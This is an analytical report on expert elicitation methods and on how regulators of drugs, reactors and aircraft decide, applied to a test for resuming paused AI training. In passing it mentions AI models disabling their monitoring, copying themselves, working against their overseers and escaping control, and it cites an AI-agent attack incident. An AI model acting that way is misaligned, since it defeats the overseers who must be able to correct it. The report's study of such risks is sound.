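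The best-known procedures differ mainly in how they handle discussion. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymous questionnaires over several rounds, and a facilitator shares the answers with them between rounds. Anonymity keeps eminent members from dominating, but experts who never talk find it harder to clear up misunderstandings. Hanea and colleagues warn that answers may converge without becoming more accurate. In the Sheffield method (SHELF), experts make private estimates, then meet and agree on the probabilities that a rational, impartial observer would hold after listening to them. This gives governments a single answer that the panel supports, though the pressure to agree may hide doubts.

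The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) keeps the discussion but doesn't require agreement. For each quantity, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest, their best estimate, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. After the discussion, they give second estimates privately, and the organisers combine these mathematically. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026), a guide for clinical trials, suggests practising on a question such as the temperature at noon tomorrow. It estimates that preparation will take between two weeks and four months, and the elicitation itself two to six weeks. That is short compared with Finke's five years for drafting the conditions.

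### Cooke's classical model

None of these procedures, by itself, shows which experts to believe. In 1988 Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed testing the experts. In their method, called the classical model, experts answer both the target questions, which the organisers want answered, and seed questions, whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. Experts who do better on the seed questions get more weight on the target questions.

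For each question, an expert usually gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance, and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. They give the same middle values, but Expert A's ranges are much narrower than Expert B's. The true answers fall as follows:

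| | Below the 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected on average | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Expert A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Expert B | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The *calibration score* measures how compatible these counts are with the probabilities the expert stated. Let *N* be the number of seed questions, *p*ₖ the expected share of answers in interval *k*, and *s*ₖ the actual share. The test statistic is

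*T* = 2*N* × Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ/*p*ₖ),

where empty intervals count as zero. For Expert A,

*T* = 20 × [2 × 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45)] = 20 × (1.075 − 0.324) ≈ 15.0.

For Expert B,

*T* = 20 × [2 × 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45)] ≈ 2.1.

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance. It is calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, since the fourth share follows from the other three. Expert A scores about 0.002 and Expert B about 0.55. An expert with counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1 would score higher still, at 0.83, because someone who claims 90% confidence should occasionally be wrong.

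An expert could get a good calibration score by giving such wide ranges that they would be useless. The *information score* penalises this. For each question, the organisers take a background range that covers all the experts' values and the true answer, and extend it by 10% at each end. If *r*ₖ is the share of this range that interval *k* takes up, the expert's information on that question is Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ/*r*ₖ), and the score is the average over the questions. Suppose the background range is always 0 to 100. Expert A answers 45, 50 and 55 each time, and Expert B answers 20, 50 and 80. Their information scores are:

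A: 0.1 ln(0.05/0.45) + 0.9 ln(0.45/0.05) ≈ 1.76

B: 0.1 ln(0.05/0.20) + 0.9 ln(0.45/0.30) ≈ 0.23

Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score. The products are about 0.003 for A and 0.125 for B, so B gets 97.5% of the weight. Expert A is almost eight times as informative, but B's calibration score is about 300 times as high. The full model also gives no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off. The organisers choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast its best score on the seed questions.

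Suppose the two experts then estimate the probability that resuming training would cause a catastrophe. A says 5%, B says 0.5%, and the treaty's limit is 1%. With equal weights, the combined estimate is 2.75% and the halt continues. With performance weights, it is about 0.6% and training may resume. The seed questions would have decided whether training could resume, so governments would have good reason to argue about which ones to ask.

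### Do the weights improve the answers?

*Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports calibration scores for 322 experts in 33 studies, on subjects such as public health and invasive species. Only 87 experts scored above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001, so the typical expert was poorly calibrated. Two-thirds of the studies had at least two experts who scored above 0.05, but a fifth had none. Other ways of identifying the best experts work poorly. Experts' ratings of each other track experience and publications but not performance, and weighting experts by citations can produce badly calibrated forecasts.

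Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights in the same 33 studies. Performance weights had the better combined score in 32 of them, but the analysts used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which favors performance weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes this criticism of earlier tests of the model, and adds that those tests measured success by the same product of calibration and information that determined the weights.

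Colson and Cooke therefore also set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights still did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if there were no real difference. The performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but somewhat less well calibrated. The World Health Organization found a similar trade-off when it asked experts which foods cause disease. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* reports that performance weights had the better combined score in 62% of 112 panels, while equal weights were slightly better calibrated.

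This trade-off may favour equal weights for a resumption test. A narrower estimate helps a fishery manager, who has to choose a catch limit and can correct it next year. States deciding whether to lift a pause should worry more about an overconfident forecast, since the part of the range it leaves out might contain the catastrophe.

Other tests are less favourable to performance weights. An early study left out one seed question at a time and predicted it using weights based on the others. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 cases, which could easily be chance, and a later analysis of 40 studies found no significant difference. Cooke replies that leaving out questions one at a time biases the test. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and it comes up heads and tails equally often. The two experts get equal weight, and their combined forecast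 is 50%. If an analyst removes one tail from the record, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that performance weights would do better in a less biased test on a new subject.

Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, tried the classical model on 58 people's predictions about the Great Barrier Reef. They conclude that performance weights can help but that nobody can guarantee this in advance. They also point out that the model counts an exactly correct middle value as falling in the second interval. An expert who got nine out of ten middle values exactly right could therefore have counts of 1, 9, 0 and 0. By the formula above, that expert's calibration score would be about 0.003, almost as bad as Expert A's.

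Performance weights can also concentrate power. In 15 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, one version of the model gave all the weight to a single expert, usually because adding anyone else diluted the best forecast. Engineers might accept that, but the United States and China are very unlikely to let one person, perhaps from the other country, decide whether training resumes. *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments* describes a case in which one method gave over 90% of the weight to two experts with opposing answers to the main question.

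### Reactors and earthquakes

The nuclear industry has relied on structured judgment for decades because it cannot wait for enough severe accidents to estimate their frequency. In the late 1980s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assessed the risk of severe accidents at five American power plants in a study called NUREG-1150. *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis* (Hora and Iman, 1989) explains that, after critics faulted the study's earlier use of experts, its organisers sought people with diverse opinions, trained them to avoid common errors in estimating probabilities, and documented their reasoning.

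The organisers divided possible accidents into stages and put narrow questions to specialist panels, rather than simply asking how likely a disaster was. An NRC report on one panel lists six questions, including how much hydrogen a damaged reactor would produce and whether heat would burst a main pipe before the reactor vessel failed. Specialists in metal or steam know a good deal about such questions, even if they have never seen a reactor melt down. The risk analysts could then combine the panels' answers.

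For earthquakes, the NRC turned to guidelines from the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) after two large studies in the 1980s produced quite different hazard estimates for the same nuclear plants in the eastern United States. The process has four levels. At the lowest, a small team reviews existing data and models. At the highest, a panel of experts attends a series of workshops, and each member builds a separate assessment. *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018) provides the NRC's current guidance.

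A SSHAC study's hazard estimate must represent the "center, body, and range of the technically defensible interpretations", according to a nuclear standard that Sandia National Laboratories cites. The study doesn't try to make the experts agree. The process also separates roles that an ordinary committee combines. Some scientists argue for their own models, while others must evaluate every model, including those they dislike. Independent reviewers follow the work and can object if the evaluators ignore a credible view.

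If the nine-member panel followed this approach, it would not have to hide the gap between estimates of 0.01% and 20% in an average. The evaluators would examine the assumptions behind each estimate and drop it only if those assumptions could not be defended. Governments would then have to decide how to act on the remaining range, which would be harder than comparing one number with a limit. Seismologists at least have records of thousands of smaller earthquakes, which they can use to rule out many models.

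### From benchmark scores to estimates of harm

Since 2025, researchers have used these procedures to turn AI test results into estimates of harm. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) studied the step of an imagined attack on a large company in which criminals create and deploy malware. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success at this step without AI at 25%. Murray and colleagues chose five tasks from the hacking benchmark Cybench that had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each task, they asked cybersecurity experts how likely the criminals would be to succeed if their AI model could solve that task but nothing harder.

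The experts met online in two groups for two hours, following the IDEA protocol, and had 15 minutes for each task. Of the 20 people invited, seven answered every question, and Murray and colleagues discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood what was being asked. The remaining answers implied that the models of early 2025 raised the chance of success to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%.

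The two groups disagreed sharply. By the fourth task, the three people who answered in one group gave final estimates of 55%, 60% and 60%, while both people who answered in the other gave 33%. The first group thought such a capable model would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The second thought benchmark tasks were too tidy to reveal much about real attacks. Discussion brought estimates closer together within each group, so if Murray and colleagues had convened only one group, they would have seen close agreement and might have trusted the result. They advise measuring the harm more directly, for example by testing how much AI helps people carry out a realistic task, instead of building more benchmarks of this kind.

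Larger projects followed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covers several types of attack and used two rounds of estimates from nine experts. For one ransomware scenario, each expert had to estimate ten risk factors at five levels of AI capability, which meant 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study in which 272 experts estimated the severity of harm from different AI risks over five years in two scenarios. It covers far more than hacking, but people qualified for it through their experience or publications, without any test of their estimates.

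These studies make disagreements easier to locate, but they don't yet provide a number that could safely be used to decide when training resumes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) called estimates of AI risk "highly unreliable" and recommended using them to inform decisions but not to determine them. The newer studies cover a few risks in more detail, but nobody has compared their estimates with what later happened. The AI Futures Project would ideally like a ceiling on monthly risk, which would also require new estimates every month.

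### What would the seed questions be?

To use Cooke's model for a resumption test, the organisers would need seed questions that have answers and that only someone who judges unprecedented AI risk well would tend to get right. Nobody knows which questions would meet this requirement. General-knowledge questions wouldn't, because experts do no better on them than other people, and their scores don't predict how well they do in their own field. Colson and Cooke warn that decision-makers will reject the weights given to experts if they don't accept the seed questions as a fair test. They also note that expert judgment is the wrong tool for subjects with no relevant measurements, such as the behaviour of a god. It is better suited to a subject like the toxicity of a new substance in humans, which scientists could measure in principle and for which they have related data from animals. AI catastrophe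 falls somewhere between these two examples.

The most promising precedent may be a study of the Great Lakes, which asked nine experts how the fisheries and other benefits of the lakes would have fared if ships had never brought in invasive species. Because nobody can observe that outcome, the organisers also asked 13 seed questions about the actual lakes in 2006, such as the weight of the commercial catch, whose answers the government had not yet published. A resumption panel could similarly predict the results of forthcoming tests on existing models, such as how often a model will try to disable its monitoring, how long a new safeguard will withstand public attempts to break it, or how many errors an audit will find in a company's compute records. Evaluators could produce many of these questions during a pause. The comparison is limited, however, because lakes without invasive species would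 still have had much in common with the actual lakes, while an AI system that can escape human control may differ from today's models in ways that none of these questions would test.

The answers would also be related. If safeguards turn out to be weaker than everyone expected, experts may get a dozen questions wrong for the same reason. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reports simulations with dependent questions in which the usual test rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions is worth more than about 15 independent ones. Calleo's proposed corrections require an estimate of how closely the questions are related.

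Another approach is to divide the danger into steps, as the reactor analysts did, and test experts only on the steps that researchers can measure. A panel might have good evidence about whether a model can copy itself to another computer and whether a company would notice, but much less about whether the model would try to copy itself. The method therefore works better for misuse by criminals, whose aims are familiar, than for the loss of control that Scher and colleagues fear most.

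Organisers could also use seed questions only to screen panel members, and give equal weight to everyone who remains. Someone whose 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time is overconfident, at least on those questions, and governments could require that person to retrain or leave the panel. This avoids the claim that a good score on near-term questions shows insight into extinction, a claim for which the 2022 forecasting tournament found no support. It also fits the evidence better. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* points out that performance weights have had their successes with estimates of quantities, such as tonnes of fish, rather than with probabilities of single events.

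When a probability is very small, organisers can ask experts for its ratio to a base case, which is easier to judge. In a review of one nuclear elicitation, which the NRC published, the reviewer approved of this method because people are bad at estimating small probabilities directly. A panel could say how many times more dangerous a larger training run would be than one that states already allow. But somebody would still have to estimate the base case's probability before the panel could say whether the risk was below 1%.

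Seed questions also can't stop an expert from answering the real question dishonestly. Someone whose government wanted the halt to continue could answer all ten seed questions as accurately as possible, earn most of the weight, and then put the probability of catastrophe at 9%. The calibration score would not reveal this, because it covers only questions with known answers. The other members would have to find the weakness in that person's written reasons, so the procedure would have to require detailed reasons and give members time to challenge each other.

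## How do regulators of drugs, reactors and aircraft decide?

Regulators of drugs, nuclear reactors and aircraft regularly decide whether something dangerous is safe enough to use. Most of the laws they apply state the test in words, and over time the regulators have attached numbers to them. They can often refuse approval because of a bad number, but they seldom grant it because of a good number alone.

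### From two trials to one

To sell a drug in the United States, a company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) "substantial evidence" that it works. The legal definition, quoted in FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), requires well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug works, but it sets no significance level. The requirement dates from 1962, and according to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*, the agency took it to mean two adequate and well-controlled trials.

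A trial usually counts as positive if a drug with no effect would produce a difference as large as the one observed less than 5% of the time. Half of those chance results would favour the drug, so an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial. Its chance of passing two independent trials is 0.025², or 1 in 1,600.

How much the second trial matters depends on how many useless drugs companies test. Suppose a drug that works has an 80% chance of passing each trial:

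| Share of tested drugs that work | Useless drugs among those that pass one trial | Useless drugs among those that pass two |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 22% | 0.9% |

The second trial has a price, because a drug that works would fail at least one of the two 36% of the time.

In February 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) announced that the FDA would normally require one trial plus confirmatory evidence to approve a drug, instead of two trials. Makary was then the agency's commissioner and Prasad its top regulator of biological products. The law had allowed such approvals since 1997, and they were already the majority in cancer medicine. Prasad and Makary argue that two trials made sense when researchers understood little about how drugs worked, but that a company can now often show that its drug hits the intended target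 and changes the patient's biochemistry as expected. They add that a second trial may cost between $30 million and $150 million, and that repeating a badly designed trial can produce another misleading result. They would still consider asking for two trials if a drug's mechanism is vague or the trial measures only a short-term or indirect outcome.

In effect, they argue that most modern drugs belong in the top row of the table. The FDA's draft guidance, published in June, also explicitly takes prior expectations into account. A single trial at the usual significance level may not be strict enough if there was little reason to expect the drug to work, though the agency may accept a weaker result in some other circumstances. Statistical significance alone isn't sufficient, because a large trial can detect an effect too small to matter to patients, and FDA officials must also judge whether a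 drug's benefits outweigh its risks.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that the new default may leave the agency having to justify any demand for a second trial. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former senior officials raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. The FDA made this change without Congress amending the statute. If a treaty allowed training to resume on "substantial evidence" of safety, officials could change the test just as quickly in response to new science or political pressure.

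### Aducanumab

The FDA also consults committees of outside experts. It usually follows their votes but doesn't have to. In 2021, for example, it approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, after its committee rejected the evidence.

The manufacturer, Biogen, had run two large trials of nearly identical design and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis predicted failure. With more data, patients on the high dose appeared to have declined more slowly than those on placebo in one trial but not the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether the favourable trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the eleven members voted no and one was uncertain.

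The following June the agency approved the drug by a different route, accelerated approval, which allows a company to rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measure that officials consider reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The endpoint was the amount of amyloid plaque in the brain, which aducanumab clearly reduced. The FDA had not asked the committee to vote on whether less plaque would mean slower decline, and three members resigned in protest at the approval. As a condition of approval, Biogen had to run another trial to confirm the benefit. In January 2024 it announced that it would stop selling the drug and end that trial, which therefore never settled whether the committee or the agency had been right. Biogen said the decision had nothing to do with safety or effectiveness.

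A resumption test would depend heavily on surrogates too. In its guidance, the FDA asks for scientific evidence that a drug's effect on a surrogate correlates with its effect on patients. Researchers can collect that evidence by following patients treated with earlier drugs, but AI evaluators have no such record. A treaty's drafters would also have to decide whether a panel's finding binds governments and who chooses the question the panel answers. The FDA got around its committee's answer by relying on a question it hadn't asked the committee.

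### Numerical goals for reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had numerical safety goals since the 1980s, but it did not make them a condition for licensing a reactor. When the commission first proposed them in 1982, it wrote that they should "aid professional judgment, not replace judgment with mathematical formulas".

The final policy of 1986 has two numerical objectives. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. For example, if other accidents killed 40 in every 100,000 people each year, the first limit would be 4 deaths per 10 million people each year.

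No one can observe a risk that small at a single plant, so analysts calculate it by combining the estimated chances of many separate failures. In 1990 the commissioners noted that a sample of plants did better than the objectives, but they refused to make the objectives licensing requirements because the calculations were too uncertain. A licence depended instead on "adequate protection" of the public, which they called "a case by case finding". The NRC normally presumed that a plant met this standard if it complied with the detailed regulations, but it could demand more if someone discovered a new hazard. Its staff were to use the numerical goals to judge whether the regulations were strict enough.

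Governments could use a limit on the probability of an AI catastrophe in the same way. The limit would guide the people who write the detailed requirements, and inspectors would then check that each training run meets those requirements, without estimating the probability again. But the requirements may leave something out, so a run could meet them all and still be dangerous.

A precise numerical limit can still depend on a vague word. The 1986 policy also proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. NRC staff spent several years trying to define "large". They concluded that, at this frequency, any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to represent, and the commissioners let them stop in 1993. The staff instead used a limit of 1 in 10,000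 per year for severe damage to a reactor's core, and 1 in 10 for the chance that the containment would then fail. A fleet of 100 reactors exactly at these limits would average one damaged core per century and one failed containment per thousand years.

The goals also left out sabotage, because the NRC saw no basis for measuring the risk. An AI system that works against its overseers is more like a saboteur than a burst pipe, so a numerical goal for AI might have to leave out the danger that most worries Scher and colleagues.

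### The fault under Tsuruga 2

After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japan set up a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), and wrote stricter standards that applied to existing reactors. Operators had to show that their reactors met these standards before restarting them. The standards contain numbers, but reviewers often had to settle on other numbers during the reviews.

*Report from NRA* (Ishiwatari, 2015), a presentation by a commissioner, describes the review of two reactors at Sendai, in southern Japan. The review took over a year, with more than 60 public meetings and about 700 closed ones. The operator had proposed designing for earthquake shaking of 540 gal (a unit of acceleration), up from 372 when it built the plant. The NRA's reviewers made it assume longer faults and shallower earthquakes, and the figure rose to 620. They also made it plan for a tsunami from a huge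 rupture of an offshore trench, although there was no record of a tsunami from so large a rupture there. The highest water level in the plans rose from 2.07 to 3.52 metres.

The rule on faults looks much more mechanical. Important reactor buildings may not stand on an active fault, defined as one where movement in roughly the last 120,000 to 130,000 years "cannot be denied". Geologists can sometimes apply this limit by dating the sediment above a fault. If an unbroken layer older than the limit lies across the fault, the fault has not moved since that layer formed and does not count as active. If the fault cuts through a layer younger than the limit, it counts as active. A vein of rock that crosses the fault can provide the same kind of evidence. But many sites have no suitable layer or vein, or experts disagree about how to interpret it. According to The Japan Times' *Japanese safety standards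 will explicitly ban reactors above active faults* (2013), the standards were to require operators who could not rule out recent movement to look back about 400,000 years.

The NRA applied this rule to Tsuruga 2, a reactor on the coast of central Japan. World Nuclear News' *Tsuruga 2 non-compliant with safety standards, regulator rules* (2024) reports that an expert panel concluded in 2013 and again in 2015 that an active fault ran beneath the reactor building. The owner, the Japan Atomic Power Company, disagreed and applied for a review in November 2015. The industry association JAIF notes that the NRA took almost nine years to reach a conclusion.

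The dispute centred on a small fracture called the K fault. Kamisawa explains in *Denial of Approval to Restart due to Active Fault*, an account from a group critical of nuclear power, that the K fault branches off a large fault 250 metres from the reactor. The large fault moved as recently as about 4,500 years ago, and if it moved again, the K fault could move with it and break the ground under the building. The reviewers could not rule out that the K fault had been active within the age limit, or that it extended as far as the reactor. ABC News reported that the NRA formally refused permission to restart in November 2024, its first rejection under the 2013 standards.

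The words "cannot be denied" mattered at least as much as the age limit in deciding the case, because they put the burden of proof on the owner. Suppose geologists had given each of the two claims about the K fault a 30% chance of being true, independently of the other, so that the chance of both being true was only 9%. If the test had been whether an active fault beneath the reactor was more likely than not, the owner would have won easily. Under the actual rule it would probably have lost, since a claim with a 30% chance of being true is hard to deny. Governments drafting a resumption test would also have to choose who bears the burden of proof, and that choice might matter more than the numerical threshold.

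The rule can also cause false holds because it doesn't account for how likely the fault is to move during the reactor's remaining life, or whether engineers could protect the building if it did. A probability limit would let reviewers consider both, but they would then have to agree on an estimate. They and the owner had already spent nine years unable to agree on whether the fault was active.

Besides NRA approval, a Japanese utility by custom seeks the consent of the host town and the prefecture's governor before restarting a reactor, although no statute requires it. At Sendai, the city and the governor agreed within about two months of the NRA's approval of the basic design. This custom separates the technical finding from the question of whether local people accept the remaining risk. The "strong public buy-in" that the Future of Life Institute demands would also need somebody with the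 authority to give or refuse consent, but it is much less obvious who that would be.

### Returning the 737 MAX to service

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is probably the closest of these cases to an AI pause, because a regulator halted something already in use and then had to decide when to allow it again. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the model on 13 March 2019 and lifted the order 20 months later.

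The FAA had approved the original design in 2017, partly on the basis of a wrong estimate of how fast pilots would react if MCAS failed. That estimate mattered because how strictly engineers must guard against a failure depends on how bad its effects would be, and a slower reaction would make them worse. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that federal guidelines assumed pilots would react in four seconds. One of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic", but Boeing did not tell the FAA. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also found that the pilots in the two accidents had not responded as the safety assessments assumed.

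The experts who should have questioned such assumptions were badly placed to do so. An international review, described by Insurance Journal (2019), found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design and that they knew too little about MCAS. It also found signs that Boeing had unduly pressured employees authorized to approve design changes on the FAA's behalf.

Before the Boeing 737 MAX could return to service, the FAA first worked out what had gone wrong. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) refers to seven safety issues, including the reliance on a single sensor and the ability of the MCAS software to repeat its command. Boeing redesigned the software to use two flight computers at once, and the FAA tested how it behaved when parts failed. Engineers audited the code. Airline crews flew simulated emergencies so that the FAA could measure their workload. Regulators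 from Brazil, Canada and Europe helped test the new training on pilots with varied experience of the aircraft. The FAA's head, Steve Dickson, also took the training and flew the plane for two hours.

An advisory board that included experts from NASA and the US Air Force reviewed every proposed change. None of its members had taken part in the original approval. The FAA also invited the public to comment on the design changes and the pilot training.

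The FAA did not base its decision on a single score. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25* quotes the FAA's conclusion that the changes "effectively mitigate" the safety issues. Dickson expressed "100 percent confidence" in the aircraft. Victims' families remained critical of the review and of what they saw as the agency's close ties with Boeing, according to Flying's *FAA Approves 737 Max Service*. They had no agreed number to check the FAA's conclusion against, but they could at least examine the list of issues and the tests for each one.

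After FAA lifted the grounding order, airlines still had to install the changes and retrain their pilots before the aircraft could carry passengers again. According to FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*, each aircraft also needed a sensor test and an operational readiness flight without passengers. FAA inspectors reviewed newly built aircraft one by one. Under FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020), foreign aircraft could face restrictions in American airspace unless their own regulators required the new design or something at least as safe. States ending an AI pause could similarly lift the general ban first and then approve each developer and each training run, which would give inspectors several chances to catch a mistake.

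### Copying the industry

Regulators with a vague mandate may take their numbers from the companies they regulate. Masur and Posner (2019) call this "norming" in *Norming in Administrative Law*. An agency surveys what companies already do and sets its standard within that range, often no higher than the median. The US Clean Air Act gives one such vague mandate, telling the Environmental Protection Agency to issue "appropriate and necessary" regulations for power plants. Those words rule out both doing nothing and shutting down the industry, but they give little guidance about anything in between.

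Norming, or copying existing industry practice, is politically easy because only the worst companies have to change. The leading companies may even welcome it, since it burdens competitors that damage the industry's reputation. Masur and Posner grant that there is a case for norming when regulators are extremely uncertain about what would be best, but they object that the average company, or even a good one, may still be harming the public.

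Suppose five AI developers attack their own safeguards for 100, 200, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 hours before releasing a model. A panel told to require "adequate" testing might choose the median, 300 hours, and only two developers would have to test for longer. But the safeguard in Finke's example had survived 3,000 hours of attacks before the public broke it, so even matching the most careful developer would not have been enough.

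The uncertainty that makes norming defensible is unusually large in AI, so a panel would be strongly tempted to norm. Masur and Posner prefer cost-benefit analysis, in which an agency regulates more strictly as long as the benefits exceed the costs. For a resumption test, that would again require estimating the probability of catastrophe. A treaty could reduce the temptation to norm by requiring the panel to judge whether safeguards work against a named threat, regardless of what developers currently do.

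### What an AI panel would lack

Drug regulators can make a reasonable guess about whether a new drug will work, because they have seen others that act in the same way. The FDA relies on this knowledge when it proposes stricter trials for drugs that are unlikely to work. Reactor analysts have records of how often pumps and valves fail. But a panel on AI would have to start from estimates as far apart as those in the 2022 forecasting tournament.

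Regulators who make many decisions can also tolerate some errors. If the FDA's new default lets through a few more useless drugs but gets many useful ones to patients sooner, the tradeoff may be worthwhile, and if it isn't, the agency can change the default again. It can also withdraw a drug, just as the FAA could ground the 737 MAX again. States that resumed AI training could not count on being able to correct a mistake.

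These regulators also drew on past disasters to write their tests. Japan tightened its standards after Fukushima, and the FAA could draw up its list of seven issues only after investigators had studied two crashes. If states halt AI training before a catastrophe, they will have to compile their list from smaller incidents, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and from failures that researchers provoke on purpose.

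## What happened when AI developers and governments applied such tests?

AI companies already apply small versions of these tests to themselves. Since 2023 the leading developers have published safety frameworks that name the abilities each company considers dangerous and describe the safeguards it will need once a model has them. The frameworks mostly govern finished models, not the restart of halted training. But the people who apply them have much the same problem as a resumption panel, since they must decide whether a new model meets criteria written before it existed.

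### How much help is "significant"?

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, compares several ways to draw that line. Most companies have settled on capability thresholds, which describe something a model can do, because compute is only a rough proxy for danger and there is too little historical data to estimate risk directly.

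The descriptions are in words. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* lists the ones that six companies used for biological and similar weapons in May 2025. These are the parts about people with limited expertise:

| Company | How much help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "material uplift" | Other tools available now |
| Anthropic | "significantly assist" | Online resources of 2023 |
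| Google DeepMind | "significantly assist" | None given |
| Meta | "sufficient" capabilities to succeed | Other tools available now |
| Microsoft | "meaningful uplift" | None given |
| OpenAI | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools of 2021 |

The Forum concedes that developers must use their own judgment about how much help is "significant", which makes it hard to compare one company's finding with another's. A numerical threshold wouldn't make the findings comparable unless companies also agreed on the baseline in the last column. Suppose a beginner had a 2% chance of success with the tools of 2021, and each of five successive AI models added two percentage points. The fifth model would raise the chance only from 10% to 12% compared with what was already available, but the chance would be six times as high as in 2021.

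Test scores serve as evidence of whether a model has met these worded thresholds. The Forum advises companies to combine several kinds of evidence because no single evaluation is likely to be decisive, but says it is still unclear which combination is enough.

### Could a model replace a junior researcher?

According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company added a threshold in October 2024 for AI that could significantly advance AI development. In the same revision it stopped specifying evaluations in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two. A model reached the lower level if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The company would then have to explain how it had reduced the risks from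 a model pursuing goals of its own.

Anthropic at first relied on task scores to show that its models were below this level. A low score was good evidence, because a model that failed at short research tasks could hardly replace a researcher. But researchers also spend weeks on vague problems and work with other people, so a high score didn't show that a model could replace them, and staff had to look more closely.

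In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the scores it had set in advance. Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that most of the automated tests no longer helped to rule out the capability. The new model scored 0.612 on one set of research tasks, above the cut-off of 0.6. On another task, using an experimental setup, it made a piece of code run 427 times as fast. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup. Yet the model just missed an easier target, which was to solve half of 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Flaws that OpenAI found in some of the benchmark's tasks may explain the miss.

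Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's judgment. For Opus 4.5, it surveyed 18 of the heaviest users inside the company, none of whom thought the model could do an entry-level researcher's job. For Opus 4.6, it surveyed 16 technical employees, not only heavy users. It asked them whether three months of improvements to the software and tools around the model would, with more than 50% probability, make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted those last five, some of whose other answers seemed inconsistent. It concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and reported the result as 0 of 16.

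In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. One of the 16 respondents had never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was fifteen people below 50% and one unknown. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the survey would have recorded a unanimous "unlikely" even if all 16 had put the chance at 40%. One heading in the questionnaire referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", and only the people whose answers implied more danger got a follow-up message. METR had no reason to think Anthropic pressed these people hard, but it saw only summaries of what they had said.

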